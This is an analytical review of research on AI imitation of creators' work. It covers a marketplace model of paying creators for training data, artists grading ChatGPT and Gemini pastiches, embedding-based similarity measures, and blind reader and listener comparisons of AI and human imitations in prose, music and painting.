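**With payment**, the platform also gives creators half of its AI income, divided equally between those who allow training. It now keeps half of every sale, so it prefers the sale with the higher price. Selling a creator's picture is worthwhile only above 0.7, the price of an AI picture. Nobody values the weaker creator's work at more than 0.6, so the platform sets her price too high for anyone to buy. For the stronger creator's work, it maximises (*P* − 0.7) × (0.8 − *P*), which gives a price of 0.75 and 5% of buyers. The other 95% buy AI pictures and spend 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The two creators split half of that, so the weaker one receives about 0.166.

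| | Before AI | AI, training unpaid | AI, training paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.473 | 0.75 |
| Price of AI pictures | none sold | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weaker creator's share of buyers | 25% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Stronger creator's share of buyers | 45% | 32.7% | 5% |
| AI's share of buyers | none sold | 54.6% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income before costs | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.166 |
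| Stronger creator's income before costs | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.185 |
| Platform's profit | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.351 |

When the weaker creator is paid, she loses all her customers and becomes a supplier of training data, but her income grows to more than five times what it was. She loses her buyers because the platform no longer needs to protect her sales to keep her pictures, not because the AI has become better or cheaper.

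With these numbers, the platform earns less when it pays creators, so a law would have to require payment. Buyers who liked the creators' work also lose, because they now pay more for it or switch to AI pictures priced at the most they would pay.

The weaker creator is free to refuse training, but if she alone opted out at these prices, she would earn nothing. The AI would make no sales and so have no income to share, and nobody would pay 0.75 for her own pictures. She formally consents, but the platform has set the prices so that she gains nothing by refusing.

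This result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that a creator who leaves can take her work out of the AI. That holds where licences need renewing or a model needs a steady supply of new pictures. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights would have less reason to protect creators' sales. In the example, if such a platform did not pay creators for the AI's use of their work, it would earn 0.7 from each AI sale and at most 0.4 from each sale of a creator's picture. It would therefore send every buyer to the AI, and the creators would earn nothing. Compulsory payment would then raise both creators' incomes, and the stronger one would win back her 5% of buyers. Developers who have already copied work from the internet are closer to having permanent rights than to the position assumed in the paper.

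The model also has only two creators, each essential to the AI. Shutterstock has a vast number of contributors, so losing one illustrator would barely affect it. Her threat to leave protects her sales only if many others would leave with her or if customers want her work specifically. The paradox therefore applies best to well-known artists and organised groups, while most contributors have little protection to lose by being paid.

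Who sets the prices also matters. In the model, the platform sets the price of creators' work, as stock libraries do, but a freelance illustrator sets her own fees and could undercut the AI for clients who like her style.

The paper's result also depends on the AI being easy to use. Luo and colleagues find that moderate prompting effort changes little. In the example, the weaker creator regains customers once the burden of prompting exceeds about 0.24, roughly a third of what an AI picture is worth. Image generators have become easier to direct, which moves real markets closer to that result.

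Half of all AI income is a generous share. If the creators' share were below about 9%, with the other numbers unchanged, the weaker creator's payment would not cover her costs, and the platform would again have to leave her some customers to keep her pictures. How the creators' share is divided between them matters less. If they were paid in proportion to quality, she would get about 0.14 instead of 0.17 and would still sell nothing.

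A scheme can therefore raise artists' incomes while ending their sales, and policymakers have to decide whether they are trying to protect income or sales. Someone who draws mainly for money may welcome the change, but an illustrator who wants clients and a reputation loses both because buyers no longer choose her work. Luo and colleagues also leave open whether displaced creators would keep making new pictures. If they stopped, the AI would have to keep learning from their existing work.

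## Twelve artists judge machine pastiches of their own work

Luo and colleagues' marketplace model sets the quality of AI pictures in advance, so it can't show how good real machine pastiches are. Artists know their own originals best, and Dinu and colleagues asked twelve of them, from Romania, Bulgaria, France, Austria and the United Kingdom, to grade machine imitations of their work. A March 2026 paper covers pictures by ChatGPT, and a July 2026 paper repeats the experiment with Google's Gemini.

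Each artist supplied images of three works, preferably in different styles or techniques. The works included paintings, drawings, sculptures and installations. The researchers gave each image to each generator with the same prompt and got two new pictures, so each generator produced 72 pastiches of the 36 originals.

The researchers wrote the prompt themselves. It called for the artist's "spirit, technique and style" in a new composition and concept, but also included the instruction "Do not make derivatives". These instructions are hard to satisfy together, because any pastiche derives from someone else's work. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have biased the results.

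### Two sets of grades

The artists gave the work two grades from 1 to 10, one for how far they recognised their own artistic language and visual style in it and one for its aesthetic or artistic value. They also wrote down what the pictures inspired or made them think.

| Average grade out of 10 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of their own style | 3.58 | 4.99 | +1.41 |
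| Aesthetic or artistic value | 4.83 | 4.26 | −0.57 |

The July paper reports a fall in value of 0.67, but its averages differ by 0.57. All four averages are below 5.5, the middle of the scale, though grades varied widely between artists.

On average, the artists rated Gemini's pictures as more like their own work but liked them less. An artist could reasonably grade that way, since a picture that strays from her style may be interesting in its own right, while she is likely to compare a close imitation with her own work. But the averages do not show whether the same artists raised one grade and lowered the other. Neither paper tests whether chance could explain the changes, which is a serious possibility with twelve judges. The artists had also done the exercise once before they saw Gemini's pictures, so their standards may have shifted.

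### What the artists saw

Ion Grigorescu lent *Măriuca*, a 1974 painting. He said it was about an idea and the emotion behind it, and that he had not aimed for visual perfection. He found that spirit only in the bed cover of ChatGPT's version, and the rest seemed to him visually excessive. He asked who had taught AI to "paint", and compared the results to the Munich academy of 1900.

Grigorescu thought that Gemini had followed his concept and composition but failed in spirit, technique and style, the reverse of what the prompt had asked for. A picture of a young man rising from a chair reminded him of the Austrian expressionist Egon Schiele, and he called it "closer to forgery than to pastiche". Dinu and colleagues noticed that Gemini often fell back on famous art, including Schiele's and Grant Wood's *American Gothic*. A likely reason is that its training data contain far more Schiele than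 Grigorescu, so a request based on one Grigorescu painting can produce a picture that looks more like Schiele's work.

Tom Chamberlain, from the United Kingdom, makes, erases and redraws marks until the surface of a drawing is almost ethereal. ChatGPT's pastiche of his drawing *Dimmer* had none of that depth, and he wanted "more hand, more touch". Part of this complaint would apply to any picture on a screen, including a photograph of *Dimmer*. His other remark is harder to attribute to the screen: the pastiches made him "worry about my work looking like something", by which he meant cliché or formalism. He compared them to paraphrase and said they gave him "things to think against".

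Some of Gemini's colours looked dirty to Oana Năstăsache. She would never have combined the ochre and green, which felt "cold and muddy", and she found the surfaces "placed without any sense of composition". Philip Patkowitsch thought the Gemini pictures presented his work better, but only because they used parts of the original images, and he raised the question of copyright infringement. The prompt had forbidden copying, so if Gemini also copied from other artists, some of its gain in recognition came from breaking the instructions.

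Both generators tended to complete works that the artists had deliberately left unfinished, as someone had done to Keith Haring's canvas. Gemini did better with collages and installations than with paintings, but the researchers found that the results often looked like mere accumulation.

Both generators also missed the irony of Ciprian Mureșan's *Pioneers*. Mureșan has mocked pioneers elsewhere. Neuer Berliner Kunstverein's catalogue entry *The Pioneer* describes a five-second animated film of 2010 in which a boy sniffs glue from a plastic bag. Anyone who knew that film would expect irony in his other pioneers, but the researchers gave the generators only an image and a prompt. Both generators drew patriotic drummers instead, and Dinu and colleagues suggest that the drummers look alike because the companies trained their models on the same pictures. But the drummer was a stock figure of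 pioneer propaganda, so models trained on two quite different collections could also have drawn similar drummers.

### Likeness as a distance

The researchers also compared the pictures by computer, using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a vision model produces from pictures. Similar pictures get similar lists. For two lists, *a* and *b*, the researchers calculated the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

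Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a model described each work with only two numbers and gave an original the list (3, 4). For a pastiche at (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both lists have length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A pastiche at (6, 8) has a distance of 0 because its list points in the same direction as the original's, even though its numbers are twice as large. A pastiche at (4, −3) has a distance of 1 because its list is at a right angle to the original's.

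Dinu and colleagues used five models. AdaIN-Style relies on VGG19, an older network whose filters respond to small patterns such as edges and patches of colour. For each of 960 filters, AdaIN-Style records the average response across the picture and how much the response varies, giving 1,920 numbers. It doesn't record where anything is, so it measures only texture and colour, and a painting cut into large tiles and shuffled would get almost the same numbers.

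The researchers also used VGG19 by itself. They took 4,096 numbers from late in the network, where the responses reflect shapes and objects more than surface, and called them perceptual features. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures paired with text, so its 768 numbers mostly reflect what a caption would mention. DINOv2 was trained on pictures alone, and the researchers used its 1,024 numbers to measure fine detail and composition. They treated the 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50 as a measure of artistic style, but ResNet-50 is a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, and they describe no further training on art.

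| Vision model | What the researchers use it for | ChatGPT, first pastiche | ChatGPT, second pastiche | ChatGPT, average | Gemini, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN-Style | Texture and colour | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| CLIP | Meaning | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| ResNet-50 | Artistic style | 0.427 | 0.481 | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| DINOv2 | Fine detail and composition | 0.441 | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.461 |
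| VGG19 | Perceptual features | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.674 | 0.699 |

ChatGPT and Gemini performed similarly, except that Gemini's pastiches were 15% closer to the originals in meaning. Gemini's two pastiches of the same work also differed from each other about 10% more, on average, than ChatGPT's did. Choosing between attempts could matter more than choosing a generator. On VGG19, the distances of ChatGPT's two pastiches from the same original typically differed by 0.111, more than four times the gap between the two generators' averages.

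Dinu and colleagues conclude that both generators reproduce texture and colour very well but fail to reproduce composition, a failure they call the "compositional gap". But the prompt told the generators to change the composition. A generator that followed the prompt would also produce a large distance on DINOv2, so the distance alone doesn't show that the generators failed.

Comparing one row of the table with another is also unsafe, because each model has its own scale. If a model gives two pictures the lists (5, 0) and (0, 5), the lists have nothing in common and their distance is 1. If the model adds a third number that is large for every picture, say 20, the lists become (5, 0, 20) and (0, 5, 20), and the distance drops to 1 − 400/425, or about 0.06. AdaIN-Style may well behave like this, since none of its numbers can be negative and some filters probably respond strongly to almost any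 picture.

The researchers could have checked by measuring the distance between works by two different artists. On AdaIN-Style, a distance of 0.06 would be a close match if two artists' works were 0.30 apart, but the generators would have achieved very little if those works were 0.07 apart. Neither paper reports this comparison.

The March paper illustrates the gap with two examples that appear to be swapped. It says that a pastiche of Năstăsache's work kept the texture and lost the structure, and that a pastiche of Mureșan's did the opposite, but its own measurements indicate the reverse. Năstăsache's example has a DINOv2 distance of 0.269, well below average, and an AdaIN-Style distance of 0.070, slightly above average. Mureșan's has 0.584 and 0.034, so his example matches the texture but not the structure. The July paper's list of extreme cases has the two artists the right way round.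 The swap doesn't affect the averages.

Năstăsache's comments conflict with the measurements whichever way round the examples go. Gemini's pastiches of her work were among the closest to their originals in composition, as measured by DINOv2, but she complained about the composition.

### Do the distances agree with the artists?

The March paper claims that VGG19 matches the artists' judgement. It converts their average recognition grade to a distance by dividing it by ten and subtracting the result from one, which gives 1 − 0.358 = 0.642, and calls the alignment with a VGG19 distance of 0.648 perfect. But 0.648 is the average for the first pastiches only, and the average for both is 0.674. The conversion is also slightly off, because the lowest possible grade is 1, so an artist who recognised nothing would produce a distance of 0.9 instead of 1. Rescaling so that a grade of 1 becomes a distance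 of 1 gives 0.713.

Even an exact match between the averages would prove little, because the computer's distances could still conflict with the artists' grades on nearly every picture. To show agreement, the researchers would have to compare grades and distances artist by artist or picture by picture, and neither paper does so.

The match doesn't hold for the Gemini results. Recognition rose to 4.99, which by the March paper's formula should have lowered the VGG19 distance to 0.501, but the distance rose from 0.674 to 0.699. The July paper doesn't repeat the claim about VGG19 and says instead that the artists' higher recognition agrees with the computer evaluation overall, in which Gemini did better mainly on meaning and slightly on style. But three of the five distances fell and two rose, so some of the measures would have agreed with the artists' grades whichever way the grades had moved.

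Studies with many more pictures also find weak agreement. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP's scores with people's ratings of how well 953 AI-generated paintings in historical styles followed their prompts. The correlation was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between one person's ratings and another's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

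The same researchers tested CLIP on works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The version that Dinu and colleagues used ranked the right written summary first for 79% of the works, but the right style first for only 40%. CLIP's embeddings evidently reflect a picture's subject better than its style. That may explain why Gemini came closer to the originals on CLIP while missing Mureșan's irony. Pictures of a delinquent pioneer and a dutiful one would have mostly the same caption, even though one mocks the other. The March paper overstates what CLIP measures when it includes intent.

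Texture statistics did even worse in *StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which compared several automatic measures with human ratings of 728 pictures that a generator had redrawn in styles such as mosaic and impressionism. A texture measure closely related to AdaIN-Style had a correlation of 0.041 with the ratings, and CLIP had 0.168. LPIPS, which compares two pictures layer by layer inside a network, had −0.404. It gives better scores to pictures that stay close to the source, while the raters were looking for a visible change of style. VGG19's distance has a similar drawback for pastiche, because it counts a new composition as a loss of likeness.

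Three members of the project team without formal art training rated the pictures in that study, with only one rater per picture, so the correlations are rough. The evaluator that the researchers trained for the task, which is given examples of the style before scoring, reached only 0.291.

Better measures of an artist's style exist. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used a collection of work by 1,119 artists. For each of about 16,000 artworks, they searched 64,000 others for the most similar one. The closest match was by the same artist 26% of the time with texture statistics from VGG, 59% with a large version of CLIP, and 65% with a measure they had trained specifically on style. Dinu and colleagues did not include this last measure among their five.

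Any of these measures will suit some artists better than others. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) had a program assign 320 paintings from four movements to a movement based on their nearest neighbours. With CLIP embeddings, accuracy was 87%, but it fell to 77% when Ashton removed each painter's other works from the pool so that the program couldn't succeed by recognising the painter. Accuracy hardly changed for Impressionism but dropped from 71% to 51% for Surrealism, which was also the weakest movement with DINOv2 and ResNet-50. Ashton attributes this difference to the Surrealists having an idea in common rather than, like the Impressionists, a way of painting.

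The Bucharest artists are closer to the Surrealists in this respect. Dinu and colleagues describe their sample as conceptually homogeneous and write that in contemporary conceptual art, the look of a work is inseparable from its theory. They therefore applied the measures to the kind of art such measures probably handle worst.

### A low mark compared with what?

The March paper concludes from ChatGPT's average of 4.83 that machine pastiches are "still far behind human artistry". The experiment included no pastiches by people, so nobody knows how a human imitator would have scored. A skilled assistant working from a single photograph with the same contradictory prompt might have scored a 4 or an 8. Mixing in a few pastiches by art students would have provided a baseline for the grades.

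The artists also knew that AI had made the pictures. The question about value named ChatGPT, and later Gemini, so an artist who disliked AI could rate the pictures lower on principle, an effect that only blind comparisons can remove.

Most of the twelve belong to the same gallery and may share tastes and opinions. The July paper lists this as a limitation and proposes adding detailed figurative art to the study and professional critics to the judges. It also says the researchers excluded photography because they regard it as a mechanical reproduction of reality, not an artwork. This is an odd reason in a study of pastiche, since the March paper lists the photographer Sherrie Levine among artists who make pastiche.

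Sculptures and installations were at a disadvantage, because a photograph shows the generator little of their depth. The pictures weren't entirely independent of one another, as one of ChatGPT's pastiches of Patkowitsch contained a version of Grigorescu's *Măriuca*. The absolute grades will soon be out of date, because OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The artists' reasons for their grades should stay relevant for longer, particularly when other artists give the same reasons under different conditions.

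### Illustrators and models trained on their own work

Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024), in *Copying style, Extracting value*, worked with four professional illustrators in New York with eight to eleven years of experience. With their consent, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on 30 images from each illustrator's portfolio. Each illustrator then spent two to three hours prompting the model as they liked and discussing the results. The researchers had approached seven people, but three refused. One wasn't interested, and the other two felt that seeing a machine easily reproduce their life's work would be too confronting.

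The four illustrators praised textures, colours and shading, usually in small areas such as a cloud or the folds of a shirt, but these parts never combined into their style. One said that the model got her proportions, colours and marks right, "but then it just chops them up so weirdly". Nobody had told this model to avoid the illustrators' own compositions, so the complaint is better evidence of a compositional gap than the Bucharest distances are. However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already an old model, and 30 pictures is a small training set.

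The illustrators also rejected the assumption in much style-transfer software that style is separate from subject. The same illustrator recalled drawing herself holding herself in her hands for a school exhibition of self-portraits, because she didn't know "how to convey style in just the face". The models' imitations were closer when the illustrators asked for things they usually draw. Another spent a long time describing a Humpty Dumpty with big hands and a bow tie. The researchers also had everyone try "the last supper", and those results looked less like the illustrators' work.

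By this account, a generator that changes an artist's concept also changes part of her style. Many artists may therefore consider it impossible to follow the Bucharest prompt, which specified the artist's style with a new concept.

They also described style as something that changes while they work. One said that an unfamiliar commission forces her to experiment until she discovers something new, and that the model couldn't do this because it "can only reproduce what has already been done". A generator with wider training would produce more variety, but she wanted variety guided by her own taste.

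All four were harder on imitations of their own work than on imitations of one another's. One complained that her model's pictures lacked the thick and thin lines she enjoys balancing. A colleague was shaken by how well the same pictures caught the artist's brushwork, but admitted that she didn't know the work very well. Illustrators who were close friends noticed more mistakes, such as a boot that one of them would never have drawn.

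Vanity could explain some of this, but not why friends are stricter than acquaintances. Familiarity with the work explains both. It also suggests that the Bucharest grades understate how convincing the pastiches would look to anyone else, because each artist graded only imitations of their own work. Dinu and colleagues could easily test this by having the twelve artists grade imitations of one another's work.

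Even artists who know their work well can misjudge it. In *AI-Experiment* (Egger and Furer, 2026), the computer scientist Bernhard Egger fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on his co-author Hans Furer's paintings, decade by decade. Furer said that one picture showed the model did not understand his work, because it had filled the white border he usually leaves. When they checked, they found that some of his own paintings in the training set also had filled borders.

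Furer got more out of the exercise than most of the Bucharest artists. The model had invented crowded backgrounds where he tended to paint calm ones, and he liked them enough to start experimenting with wild backgrounds himself. He had advantages the twelve lacked. He and Egger chose one picture per decade from 200, and he repainted each choice in acrylic on a canvas a metre square, deciding the exact colours and how to handle the paint. He is also a co-author and has a book about the project, so he is hardly neutral.

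When Porquet and colleagues asked the four illustrators whether they worried about models replacing them, all four said no. One argued that tools don't supply taste, since designers with every font available still make terrible choices. The researchers are less confident. They argue that a shallow copy may be enough for clients, who want predictable pictures quickly and cheaply, and that this is how illustrators can lose work to a tool they find useless.

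No client took part, so the researchers' evidence about clients is second-hand. It comes mainly from one illustrator, who said a client had wanted 30 images and an animation in two weeks and had briefed her as if "prompting me like an AI". She thought such clients might believe the imitation was good enough, but that they still depended on her ability to adapt her style to new subjects. The illustrators' grading of copies of one another's work is better evidence for the researchers' view. If a fellow professional who knows the work slightly finds the copy convincing, a client who knows it less is likely to find it more convincing.

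## What people prefer when they do not know the maker

The Bucharest experiment had neither blind judging nor human imitations for comparison. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) included both in a test of prose. Three AI models and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs), imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers chose between a human and a machine version without knowing which was which.

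All the imitators worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of another of the author's passages. They had to write their own version of that passage in the author's voice, in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 an excerpt with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each imitated all 50 authors from the prompt alone.

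The researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors, all living. They cut each book into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise them, and trained each model to turn the summaries back into its author's prose. They left the passages that the imitators had to rewrite out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one excerpt, which was judged against the three human versions.

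The 28 writers were the expert judges, but they never judged their own work. Another 516 people with college degrees, recruited online in the United States and Britain, were the general readers. To judge quality, readers saw one human and one machine excerpt and picked the better written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt closer to its voice.

### Who won, and by how much

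Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing something are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. Suppose experts choose the machine's excerpt in 74 of 100 comparisons. The odds of choosing the machine are 74 to 26, or about 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is 2.85 divided by 0.35, or about 8.1. A ratio of 1 means readers have no preference, a ratio above 1 means they prefer the machine's excerpts, and a ratio below 1 means they prefer the human's.

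An odds ratio of about 8 here means that readers chose the machine's text nearly three times as often as the human's, not eight times.

| Readers | Judging | Prompted models: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
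| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The researchers published the shares for the fine-tuned models, and the shares for the prompted models can be calculated from the odds ratios in the same way. They say experts preferred human writing to prompted text six- to eight-fold, but the experts chose the human version only between two and three times as often.

After fine-tuning, the experts switched to preferring the machine's writing, strongly on style and slightly on quality, where the margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%. General readers had already liked the machine's prose when it came from a prompt, and after fine-tuning they also preferred its style. Of the 30 fine-tuned models, 29 beat the human writers on style and 28 on quality. Authors who had published more were no easier to imitate.

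These figures compare three prompted models with one fine-tuned one. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), makes a fairer comparison by looking only at GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. It uses majority verdicts and a smaller group of 131 general readers. With experts, GPT-4o won 12% of its contests when prompted and about five times that share after fine-tuning. General readers' verdicts hardly changed, and GPT-4o was already their favourite of the three prompted models.

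The general readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts. They often preferred a text because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace was known for long sentences, so readers could judge an imitation to be of lower quality because it matched the author's style.

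Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning works by removing the quirks that make machine prose recognizable. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to prefer prompted excerpts with higher detection scores. But the density of clichés explained only 16% of the link between detection scores and preference, and the three features the researchers measured explained about a quarter in total, so most of what the experts disliked in the prompted prose remains unidentified.

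Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a novel of that length. The comparison overstates the savings, because the writers' fee covers a finished manuscript and the model's cost covers only raw text. Somebody would still have to plan the book, steer the model and edit the result.

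To support this, the researchers cite a March 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. That margin is much smaller than the one for the fine-tuned models.

### Writers who learned what they had chosen

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of excerpts in which the machine's excerpt had beaten a human's. In ten pairs the losing excerpt was the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had preferred the machine's excerpt to a colleague's.

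One writer was "a little humbled, but mostly upset", and another was "pretty horrified". A writer who often edits school essays, and had felt good at spotting AI in them, found the fine-tuned texts frightening. Another, who had been proud of an imitation of Roxane Gay, now doubted their own command of language. One asked what in their own work could not be mimicked. Another had never thought a machine capable of style and found it scary to learn otherwise.

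Some writers questioned how they had judged the texts. One suspected that they had chosen the more readable text over the more unusual one. Others blamed their training. One thought the sameness of AI prose was no different from the sameness that American MFA programmes encourage, and another said that writers already carry the market inside their heads.

The interviews probably made the writers' judgement look worse than it was, because the writers received only pairs the machine had won and were not reminded how often they had picked the human. When the models had only a prompt, a majority of the experts judged the human's writing better in 83% of contests. The experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did, often for the same reasons. They reliably picked out ordinary machine prose but failed to distinguish human writers from models trained on an author's entire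 work, which is harder.

Several writers responded that the value of writing lies outside the text. One called it "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which AI takes away by removing the process. Another thought literature should bring catharsis and new understanding of the world. The view that writing helps the writer think doesn't depend on what readers prefer, so holding it after losing to AI isn't changing the standard. It is a good reason to write, although it does little to persuade readers to buy the work.

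Other writers gave reasons that do concern readers. One thought people like to have a name attached to creative work. Another argued that book buyers expect "another mind at work on the other side of this book", so hiding the use of AI deceives them.

### What 450 words leave out

The summaries in the prompts supplied much of the content of the imitations. For the imitation of Ottessa Moshfegh, the writers and models received a summary of a scene about the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the narrator watches footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower, thinks of a lost friend, and admires the woman's beauty and courage. Moshfegh invented that unsettling admiration, and the imitators only had to put it into words. Readers were comparing ways of expressing someone else's idea, so the contest does not show whether a model would have come up with it.

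A passage of this length also has no room for plot or structure, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge. Nor can readers notice repetition across texts when they see only two excerpts at a time. Xu and colleagues, as summarized in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), found that stories by language models keep reusing the same plot elements, while people rarely recreate one another's plots. Walsh and colleagues compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people and found the GPT poems far more uniform, with heavy use of rhyme and four-line stanzas. Readers who enjoy one such poem may tire of them after reading many.

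The best recent evidence on longer texts comes from translation, which is a different task from pastiche. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers compared published English translations of new French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using excerpts of about 8,000 words. Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, a lead that could be due to chance. When they compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 cases, a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. The machine translations also varied more in quality within a single book.

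Ferstler and colleagues used prompting with rounds of automatic review, without fine-tuning on a particular translator or author. Their result therefore fits the experts' verdict on prompted prose and doesn't refute their verdict on fine-tuned prose. But it weakens the assumption that prose that wins a comparison at the length of a page will also win at the length of a novel.

Readers compared the machine's imitation of Atwood with an MFA writer's imitation, not with Atwood's own prose, which they might have recognised or found online. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics, and that some writers refused to work with AI researchers. A professional parodist might have done better. So the study shows that a cheap model can outdo a talented young writer at sounding like Atwood, which is a weaker claim than the title *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained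 on Copyrighted Books* suggests.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old models. Newer ones may well do better from a prompt, so the experts' preference for humans over prompted models is the finding most likely to be out of date.

### Bach in Oregon

Music lovers had a similar shock in the 1990s. David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was struggling with an opera commission when he began writing a program to compose in his own style. According to Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, Cope discovered habits in his music through the program, including how much of it sounded like the Hungarian composer György Ligeti. Cope finished the opera and then used the program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), to imitate Bach, Chopin and Mozart.

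EMI cut a composer's works into fragments and rearranged them. In *Recombinant Music*, Cope places this in a long tradition that includes the musical dice games of Haydn and Mozart, which players could reassemble in many ways. In *Sounds Like Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter compares the program's rules to the way people solve a jigsaw. A fragment has to join smoothly to its neighbours, so that each musical line moves as it does in the source pieces. It also has to sit at a similar point in the new piece to where it sat in its source, much as a bit of sky belongs at the top of the picture.

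In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard the pianist Winifred Kerner play three pieces in the style of Bach. Bach wrote one, the computer program EMI wrote another, and Kerner's husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university, wrote the third. The audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. George Johnson's report for the New York Times, reproduced in *Music*, describes Larson as hurt.

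In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter dismissed the idea of a cheap machine composing new Chopin as a "shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In 1995 he played a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, David Cope's composition program. He found it nostalgic, slightly Polish and new, and he "was truly shaken". He had read about Cope's method without being impressed, and only the music changed his mind. He now feared that Chopin, music or the human mind might be much shallower than he had believed.

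Hofstadter's record of his lectures is a better guide to listeners than the Oregon evening. When he played his audiences short pieces by Bach and by EMI, about two thirds usually identified the real Bach. Even at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory staff took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's. But these audiences were trying to identify the real composer, and nobody asked which piece they liked better. Their answers show that EMI could pass for Bach or Chopin, while the prose study also shows that readers may prefer the machine's version.

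Hofstadter's one consolation, which Garcia quotes from the New York Times, was that EMI had no style of its own and depended on earlier composers. This didn't comfort him much, since it suggested that music might consist mostly of stock phrases. But EMI built the mazurka from Chopin's own patterns, so some of the feeling Hofstadter heard in it may have been Chopin's. The same could be true of the prose, since a model trained on all of Marilynne Robinson's novels and working from a summary of one of her passages has a great deal of her writing to draw on.

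### Pictures without labels

For images, the closest equivalent is a study by van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). They paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with 50 pictures that DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI image generator, made from prompts such as "Paul Cezanne style still life painting". They asked 127 students which picture in each pair they liked more, without mentioning AI. The students chose the DALL·E 2 picture more often than chance would explain, a moderate effect.

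Another 137 students knew that a computer had made one picture in each pair, and they identified it slightly more often than chance. The computer's picture tended to be easiest to identify in the pairs where people most often preferred it, so the features that made it recognizable seem to have been part of its appeal. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 2 had learned from images that were already popular and so produced pictures that most people find pleasing. This would support Steyerl's complaint about typical images, but it would also mean that people like them.

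The design favoured the generated pictures in several ways. The students saw small square images, 200 pixels on each side, which hid the texture of the paint and cropped the original compositions. The researchers chose the generated pictures that best fitted each painter's style and left out the painters' famous works, so a minor Cézanne faced a selected picture that looked the way most people expect a Cézanne to look. The researchers acknowledge all this. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for images, finding that people tend to like and value human art more when they choose between works side by side.

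The largest dataset comes from an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. Readers saw 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and were asked to say which ones a human had made and to name a favourite. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The typical respondent got 60% right, and the two most popular pictures were both AI-generated.

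Even people with the lowest opinion of AI art named an AI-generated picture as their favourite 47% of the time. Since 52% of the pictures were AI-generated, they chose almost as if the maker made no difference. Those most positive about AI art named an AI-generated favourite 60% of the time. These figures are limited evidence about AI-generated pictures in general, because people who make AI art submitted the ones used here, and presumably submitted their better work.

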